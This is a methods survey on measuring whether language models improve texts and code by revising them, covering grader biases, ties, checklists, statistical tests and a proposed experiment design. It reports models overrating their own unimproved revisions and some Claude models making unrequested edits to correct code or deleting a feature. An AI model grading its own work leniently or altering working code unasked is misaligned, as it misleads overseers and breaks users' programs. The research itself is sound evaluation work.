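A revision may be longer and smoother than the first draft, and it is usually shown second. Any of these differences can affect a grader's judgement. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) lengthened answers without improving them. Some graders favoured the longer versions and others marked them down, so length bias has to be measured for each grader.

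Graders can also score a text differently when they know it is a revision. Ye and colleagues had six models score refined answers with and without the revision history. Showing the history raised the average score for four graders and lowered it for two, always by less than 0.3 points, so these graders didn't consistently reward revision.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found larger effects in the opposite direction. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that gave an attempt number, called the text a revision and reported an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered seven models' ratings by up to 0.7 points and cut the share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed by 22 percentage points. The low score probably caused most of this drop, since the revision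 label alone generally had a smaller effect.

In a test with GPT-4.1 on one summary, an instruction to ignore the note didn't reduce the effect. It is safer to hide the whole history, including earlier scores and any opening line such as "Here is the improved version".

### When a model grades its own revisions

If the same model revises and grades a text, the measurement is circular. The model revises the text towards features it rates highly, then gives the result a high score for having them.

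Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias, the average gap between a model's score for its own text and the true score. In their translation test, the model listed the errors in its draft, and each error lowered the draft's score on a scale from 0 (perfect) to −25. The model then revised the draft, and the loop kept the revision only if the model scored it higher.

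One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 first translated it as being about four non-diabetic rats that developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. Two revisions did not correct these errors. The human rater's score stayed at −11, but GPT-4 raised its score to a perfect 0.

Across 50 Yoruba translations, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. The human rater, a graduate student, found no measurable improvement in the translations.

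Some of that rise could occur without any favouritism. A model's scores contain chance errors, so a loop that keeps only higher-scoring drafts will tend to keep drafts whose scores were too high by chance. Scoring the final drafts again would remove some of this error. Either way, the score used to select a revision can't also serve as evidence that the revision is better.

Using a different grader helps, but a model that prefers its own text isn't always biased, because that text may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) describes a test in which a model compares its own answer with another model's, without names, in both orders and with ties allowed. Even this test needs an outside standard to show whether a preference is justified.

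### Do models resist fixes to their own drafts?

A program can check a few properties of a text without an answer key. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction. For each draft, they found one small edit that, according to the program, fixed the problem without breaking any other instruction.

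The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The writers' rate was 5.1 points lower (95% interval from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher), so there is no sign that they resisted good edits more than the other models did.

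The comparison is imperfect because some of the outside models were much stricter than others. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, while those of the models that wrote the text ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%. The edits were also all good by the program's standard, so a model that accepts any suggestion would have looked perfectly fair.

The result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, because a model can overrate its own text and still accept a specific suggested fix. Guey and Bougault also tested only mid-priced models and simple instructions, where taste matters little.

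In 38 of the 39 cases where authors rejected an edit, they cited a flaw in it. One edit added a required name to a limerick but, according to the author, broke the rhyme scheme. The program could check that the name was there but not whether the edit had damaged the poem. Verifiable instructions remove the circularity by limiting measurement to the part of a text's quality that a program can check.

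### Ties and swapped order

For the rest, someone still has to compare the two versions. Suppose a loop revises 100 essays and every revision is exactly as good as the original. If a grader that has to name a winner picks the revision 60 times, the reported win rate is 60%, although no essay improved.

Now add 100 essays whose quality did change, 42 for the better and 58 for the worse, and suppose the grader judges all of these correctly:

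| How the grader handles equal pairs | Revision wins | Original wins | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick a winner | 102 | 98 | – | 51% |
| Calls a tie, counted as half a win | 42 | 58 | 100 | 46% |
| Calls a tie, then left out | 42 | 58 | 100 | 42% |

The forced choice makes a harmful loop look slightly helpful. Compared with counting ties as half a win, it inflates the win rate by:

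```
share of equal pairs × (share of those given to the revision - 50%)
= 50% × (60% - 50%) = 5 points
```

A paper should report wins, losses and ties separately, because how ties are counted can change the result almost as much as the bias does. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a typical tie rate of 11.4% for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers, and more ties when the models are closely matched. A draft and its revision may be even more closely matched, so ties may be more common.

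The 60–40 split could come from position if the revision always appears second and the grader favours the second text. Swapping the order in half the comparisons will cancel this effect. Showing every pair in both orders also reveals whether the grader prefers a position or a particular text. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, did this with 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B always named a winner, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position both times. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position in 32 pairs and the same text in 27. Swapping the order can't remove a preference for a particular text, which might reflect length, polish or a real difference that the requirements didn't cover.

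Researchers combine the two verdicts in different ways. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) counts a preference only if both orders agree, and otherwise picks the winner at random. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* counts one win and one tie as a win. Picking at random makes sense in a tournament, where one answer has to advance, but for measuring revision it seems better to record a disagreement as a tie.

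Repeating each comparison also helps, because a model grader can change its verdict on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's majority verdict, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time.

### Pairs of identical texts

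A direct way to measure false improvements is to include pairs where the "revision" is an exact copy of the original, so any preference is an error. Usami and colleagues call this error dark current, after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark.

With ties allowed, two graders called all 102 identical pairs ties under each of two prompts. But one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, named a winner in 25.8% of its verdicts on the differently worded answers. Identical answers don't differ in length or polish, so they can't reveal a bias towards longer or more polished answers. An evaluation therefore also needs many reworded pairs that people have judged equally good, because even an unbiased grader would split 100 pairs 60–40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time.

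A grader can declare too many ties. A stricter prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's false winners from 25.8% to zero, but the model then spotted an answer that met one extra requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%. This looks like the change in threshold that a no-change option can cause in a reviser. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore treats a tie as a sign that the grader resisted a bias when the answers are equivalent, and that it missed something when they differ moderately in quality.

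A grader may also ignore the tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could call a tie, but it named a winner in 97.9% of the pairs whose texts it had scored equally when grading them separately. All of these pairs had a real difference according to the reference standard, and GPT-5 picked the better text in 78.5% of them. So comparing two texts side by side can reveal real differences that separate scores miss.

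### Scoring against a fixed checklist

With a checklist, the grader answers specific questions about one version at a time, so the order and labels of the versions no longer matter. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 problems with about ten yes-or-no questions each. One question for a statistics problem asks whether the response constructs a specific counterexample for each false statement. GPT-4.1 marks every version against the same list. Experts found 96% of a sample of the questions appropriate, and GPT-4.1's marks agreed with human judgments 90% of the time.

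Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer. The prompt told it to reply TERMINATE if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine" and otherwise to continue. This no-change option is demanding because a model that considers its draft good but imperfect has to keep editing. Even so, most models stopped at around the third or fourth turn on average. None met every requirement on more than about 31% of the problems, so over-abstention was common, with models ending revision while their answers still fell short.

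Without feedback, the share of answers that met every requirement changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Counting individual requirements sometimes gives the opposite result:

| Model | Answers meeting every requirement, first → fifth turn | Requirements met, first → fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% → 31.3% | 72.5% → 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% → 29.1% | 53.4% → 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% → 16.2% | 60.7% → 56.8% |
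| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% → 7.9% | 44.8% → 34.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 completed a few more answers but lost nearly four points across all the requirements. Reporting only the strict score would hide that loss.

When the revision prompt included the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict score rose to 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can make the needed changes but struggle to identify them. But the first prompt didn't contain the checklist, so part of the gain probably came from better instructions, as in the task of using 20 to 30 given words.

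The overall scores are also a weak guide to essays, because nearly half the problems are maths or statistics. On the 142 law questions, revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. A longer essay has more chances to satisfy the points on a checklist, and becoming tedious to read doesn't lower its score unless the checklist covers readability.

### Twelve turns of ideas, code and mathematics

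Some measures of change need no grader. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics, and followed every answer for 12 turns. From the second turn, the prompt contained only the latest version and an instruction such as "improve it", without the original task or an option to keep the text unchanged.

They turned each version into an embedding *V*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated:

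```
drift from the first version = 1 - cos(V_1, V_t)
change since the last turn   = 1 - cos(V_(t-1), V_t)
growth                       = length at turn t / length at turn 1
```

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They also measured the share of two- and three-word phrases that hadn't appeared in earlier turns.

These figures can show when revisions add text but little new content. When told to make its ideas more novel, Llama-3.1-8B ended with answers more than 16 times as long as its first ones, but only 8% of the phrases in the last turn were new. Claude Sonnet 4's answers grew about fourfold, and 84% of their phrases were new.

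Drift doesn't show whether a change is good. In one task, Claude first proposed a swarm of small sensors to map ocean currents. By the third turn it was proposing quantum-entangled organisms, and by the twelfth it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the grader, raised the originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 and lowered the feasibility score from 5 to 1.

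Gemini saw all 12 versions in order, with a note that a model had been trying to improve the idea, so it wasn't grading blind. The fall in feasibility shows that it didn't favor later versions on every measure, but the rise in originality would be more convincing if it had scored the versions separately and in random order.

Javaji and colleagues evaluated code by running tests. Claude's programs passed the tests for up to 90% of tasks on the first turn, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Later prompts omitted the task description, which may account for some of the failures because the models no longer had the requirements.

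The mathematics results show the opposite, and are harder to believe. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on olympiad-level problems rose from 6.9% to 40.5% on average, and to about 82% when the prompt asked it to elaborate on each step. Gemini was given the correct solution when it graded these answers, but it again graded all 12 attempts in one prompt. Grading the final answers one at a time, and comparing them with fresh attempts at the original problems, would show how much of the gain is real.

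## What would a sound evaluation look like in practice?

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can correct its own Python functions, either alone or with the help of test results. The team collects 1,200 short tasks. Each has a few visible tests, which can be used in feedback, and a larger hidden set that never appears in a prompt. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

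The hidden tests matter because they can change the result. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, small models passed the visible tests on 42 of 290 hard cases under blind resampling, and on 35 when they saw their failed code with facts from running it. On the hidden tests, the models passed 26 cases with either method.

### The first answers

The model writes one program per task, from a prompt that states every requirement. The team freezes these programs so every arm (version of the second step) starts from the same ones.

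The first programs and the later attempts should use the same randomness setting. It can't be zero, because retries would then only repeat the first program, as Verma found. With matched settings, the first program and a fresh one are two draws from the same process, so resampling should break about as many right programs as it fixes wrong ones. A clear imbalance points to a fault in the scripts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar null test, which compares two samples from one model.

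The frozen set has to include programs that are already correct. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three recent Claude models had to review and fix five correct code changes, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When an outside checker reported nothing to fix, all three left the code alone every time. Five code changes are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but a test that used only faulty code would have missed the problem.

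The wrong programs should include near misses, which pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one. These are the programs a model is most likely to wrongly leave unchanged when it has a no-change option, as *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* showed with partly fixed bugs.

### Five arms

In the blind resampling arm, the model sees only the original task. In the other four arms, it also sees its own program. Two of these arms add a placebo notice, "We ran tests on this program", and the other two add the actual results of the visible tests. Within each pair, one prompt requires a rewritten program and the other adds the sentence "If the program needs no change, reply KEEP."

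The placebo omits whether the program passed, because a notice of failure would be false for correct programs and a truthful verdict would give the model outside information. The placebo arms therefore measure intrinsic self-correction.

The placebo should look like the real feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* used a placebo with the same template and number of bullet points as the real facts, and a script checked that it contained no function names or test content. Here, every program should instead get the same number of generic lines, because if the number matched the real feedback, the model could infer from an empty list that nothing had failed.

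| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Placebo against blind resampling | Seeing the earlier program and a request to revise it |
| Real feedback against placebo | The test results, including whether any test failed |
| With the option against without it | Permission to keep the program |
| Real feedback with the option against a fresh attempt only where a visible test failed | What the loop adds for someone who already has the tests |

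The fresh attempts in the bottom row need no extra model calls. A script keeps each first program that passed the visible tests and replaces the others with their blind resamples.

An extra arm that reports only "passed" or "failed" would separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the details. To test the details more strictly, the team can swap in another program's results. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a placebo of this kind, which randomly reassigns parts of the real feedback but keeps the template and the counts. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses feedback from another failure in the same category, which is a harder comparison because that feedback may contain advice that suits both failures. In that study, small models revised their own written instructions after seeing a failure.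 Compared with the same-category feedback, feedback on the failure itself raised its repair rate by 20 points for Qwen3-4B and by 7 points for Phi-4-mini, though the difference for Phi-4-mini was not significant.

### What would count as genuine correction

These results are invented. The model starts with 800 right programs and 400 wrong ones, of which 100 are near misses.

| Arm | Fixed (of 400) | Broken (of 800) | Final accuracy |
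|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 80 | 80 | 66.7% |
| Fresh attempt only where a visible test failed | 60 | 0 | 71.7% |
| Placebo | 50 | 70 | 65.0% |
| Placebo with the option | 40 | 10 | 69.2% |
| Real feedback | 110 | 20 | 74.2% |
| Real feedback with the option | 105 | 2 | 75.3% |

Real feedback with the no-change option seems to produce genuine correction, because it fixes far more programs than fresh attempts guided by the same tests and breaks almost no working ones. If it also beat the verdict-only and swapped-results arms, the team could attribute the gains to the details of the feedback.

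The placebo with the option gains 30 programs overall, so the model has some idea of which ones are wrong. But it fixes only half as many as blind resampling, so its repairs may be no better than fresh attempts. The team can check this by looking only at the wrong programs that the model chose to change. Suppose it changed 120 and fixed 40 of them. If blind resampling fixed only 24 of the same 120, the model's repairs were better than fresh attempts, and its total was low because it left too many wrong programs alone.

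The content of feedback can have a large effect. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), four models translated English requirements into temporal logic. They scored 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with specific feedback than when told only that their answer was wrong. This is evidence that the content helps, but judging the loop as a whole would require comparing it with a fresh attempt.

### McNemar's test

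Every arm covers the same tasks, so the comparison should use pairs. If two arms are both right or both wrong on a task, it provides no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the tasks where they differ:

```
z = (a - b) / sqrt(a + b)

a = tasks that only arm A gets right
b = tasks that only arm B gets right
```

A value of *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the model solves 75 tasks only with real feedback and the no-change option, and 32 only with the fresh attempts guided by visible tests. Then *z* is (75 − 32)/√(75 + 32), or about 4.2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

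The same formula can compare one arm's answers before and after revision, with *a* as the number of fixes and *b* as the number of breaks. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K in Zhang's study, 27 fixes and 31 breaks give a *z* of −0.5 and a *p*-value of about 0.60.

Different versions of the test can disagree. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other. The formula above gives *p* = 0.033, a variant called mid-*p* gives 0.035, and the "exact" version gives 0.053. They recommend either of the first two because the exact version is too cautious and misses real effects. Verma and *Falsification, Not Exposure* both used the exact version, which doesn't cast doubt on their significant results but makes their null results slightly weaker evidence of no effect than they appear.

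### How many tasks?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of tasks. Let *f* be the share of all tasks that revision fixes and *b* the share it breaks. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect) at the 5% level:

```
N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(f + b) - (f - b)²] / (f - b)²

f = 4%, b = 2%:
N = 7.85 × (0.06 - 0.0004) / 0.0004 = about 1,170
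```

Comparing two arms usually takes more tasks, because each adds fresh randomness, so they disagree more often. If 10% of tasks are answered correctly only in one arm and 8% only in the other, the difference is still two points, but the formula gives about 3,500 tasks.

Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest difference that a finished experiment could reliably have detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) includes an example in which two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 percentage points. In the invented example, with 107 disagreements in 1,200 tasks, it is about 2.4 percentage points.

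Several things push the required number up:

- **More comparisons.** With three main comparisons, the strictest step of Holm's correction, which guards against chance findings among several tests, raises 1,170 to about 1,560.
- **Related tasks.** Tasks from the same template or project tend to succeed or fail together. For one pair of models, Kotawala's estimate rose from 432 questions to 13,621 after accounting for subject groups.
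- **An optimistic pilot.** The planned tests in *Falsification, Not Exposure* had 72% and 83% power if the pilot's effects were accurate, but only 16% to 38% if the true effects were half as large. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter.

Online calculators can also be misleading. Three common ones give figures for unpaired data, and a tempting adjustment for pairing gives about half the correct figure (515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example).

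If tasks are scarce, the team can generate several revisions of each program. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), randomness in the answers is typically a larger source of noise in paired comparisons than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers can reduce the noise a lot. McNemar's test no longer fits, because each task now has an average score. The team can instead use a bootstrap, which redraws whole tasks at random thousands of times and measures how much the difference between arms varies.

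A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two arms are equal. To claim they are, the team should choose a margin before the run, such as two points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

### What to log

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt and raw output | Faulty parsing. One of Verma's scripts stripped the indentation from programs, which breaks Python code. |
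| Parsed answer, or a note that there was none | Format errors that look like reasoning errors |
| Explicit KEEP, default KEEP, change or failed change | Restraint that comes from the script |
| Why the output ended | Reasoning cut off by a length limit |
| A fingerprint of each output | Retries that are identical |
| Model version, settings and random seed | Results filed under the wrong model. Verma found scores recorded for a model that wasn't available. |
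| Tokens read and written | An arm that wins by using more computation |

For agents, the log should also distinguish an empty patch from a run that ran out of steps. Mehta counted only the empty patch as a decision to leave the code alone.

Invalid answers should count as wrong and stay in the total, as in Zhang's paired records. Dropping them would inflate the accuracy of an arm that often fails to produce an answer. A second analysis, limited to tasks where both answers were readable, can then show how much of the difference comes from format.

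Cut-off reasoning is easy to miss because the final answer can look normal. Zhang allowed Phi-4-reasoning-plus 1,024 tokens of reasoning, then prompted it for a short final answer. The limit cut off the reasoning in 650 of the 1,319 first attempts and 546 of the revisions. The model still got 92.5% of its first answers right, so many of the unfinished attempts must have got far enough to produce the right answer. But when a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model may have found a mistake or only got further with the calculation.

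The best remedy is a limit that few attempts reach. Otherwise, the team should report the changes separately for tasks where both attempts finished. The limit must also affect all arms equally. Verma caught a limit that cut off one arm but not another, so the gap between their scores was partly due to the limit.

### Using the rates elsewhere

A team may want to apply its measured rates to tasks it hasn't tested. Reitich examined when this works by using rates from two samples of the arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on a third.

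When the new sample had the same mix of complexity levels, a single pair of rates was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 7.1 when all the problems came from one level. The single pair did well on the original mix partly because its errors at different levels cancelled out. Using separate rates for each level also cut the average error on the worst level in each sample from 14.1 points to 9.9.

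So if the mix changes, the team should measure each group separately and weight the results by the new mix:

```
predicted accuracy = sum over groups of  w × [p(1 - g) + (1 - p)c]

w    = the group's share of the new tasks
p    = accuracy of first answers in the group
c, g = correction and corruption rates in the group
```

Reitich took *p* from the new sample, so even this method needs some scored first answers from the new population. It also needs groups of questions whose rates differ. Reitich tried grouping GSM8K questions by six simple features, such as length and number of sentences, but the rates differed only slightly between groups. Without a useful grouping, a small pilot on the new tasks is a better guide.

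A rate measured with one prompt doesn't carry over to another, even on the same tasks. When Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, the model broke 28. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

### When a break costs more than a fix gains

A working function that breaks may take down a service, while a faulty one that stays faulty leaves things as they were. In simplified form, Zhang's formula for weighing fixes against breaks also puts a price on the extra computation:

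```
value per task = f - λb - ηr

λ = cost of a break, relative to the gain from a fix
r = extra computation per task
η = price of that computation, on the same scale
```

If revision fixes 4% of tasks and breaks 2%, then ignoring the cost of computation, it is worthwhile as long as a break does less than twice as much harm as a fix does good. If a break does three times as much harm, revising 100 tasks produces a net loss equal to the benefit of two fixes.

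The team should choose λ, the weight given to a break relative to a fix, before it sees the results. It should also report the ratio of fixes to breaks, because readers may weigh breaks differently. Revision gives a net benefit only when λ is below that ratio.

Unequal costs can make an effect much harder to establish. With λ at 1.5, the net value in this example falls from two points to one, while each break adds more noise:

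```
N = 7.85 × [f + λ²b - (f - λb)²] / (f - λb)²
  = 7.85 × 0.0849 / 0.0001 = about 6,700
```

McNemar's test ignores λ, so the team would need a bootstrap here too.

### A reporting template

```
SETUP
Tasks, model version, settings, prompts:
Source of feedback, and what it reveals about correctness:
First answers:   total ___  right ___  invalid ___  cut off ___

FOR EACH ARM
Fixed:           ___ of ___ initially wrong (near misses: ___ of ___)
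Broken:          ___ of ___ initially right
Decisions:       explicit KEEP ___  default KEEP ___  failed change ___
Outputs:         invalid ___  cut off ___  identical to first ___
Tokens:          read ___  written ___

FOR EACH COMPARISON CHOSEN IN ADVANCE
Right only in A ___   right only in B ___
Difference, 95% interval, p-value, correction used:
Smallest difference detectable with 80% power:

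USE
Fixes per break (the λ at which revision stops paying):
Rates by task group, and the mix of groups tested:
```
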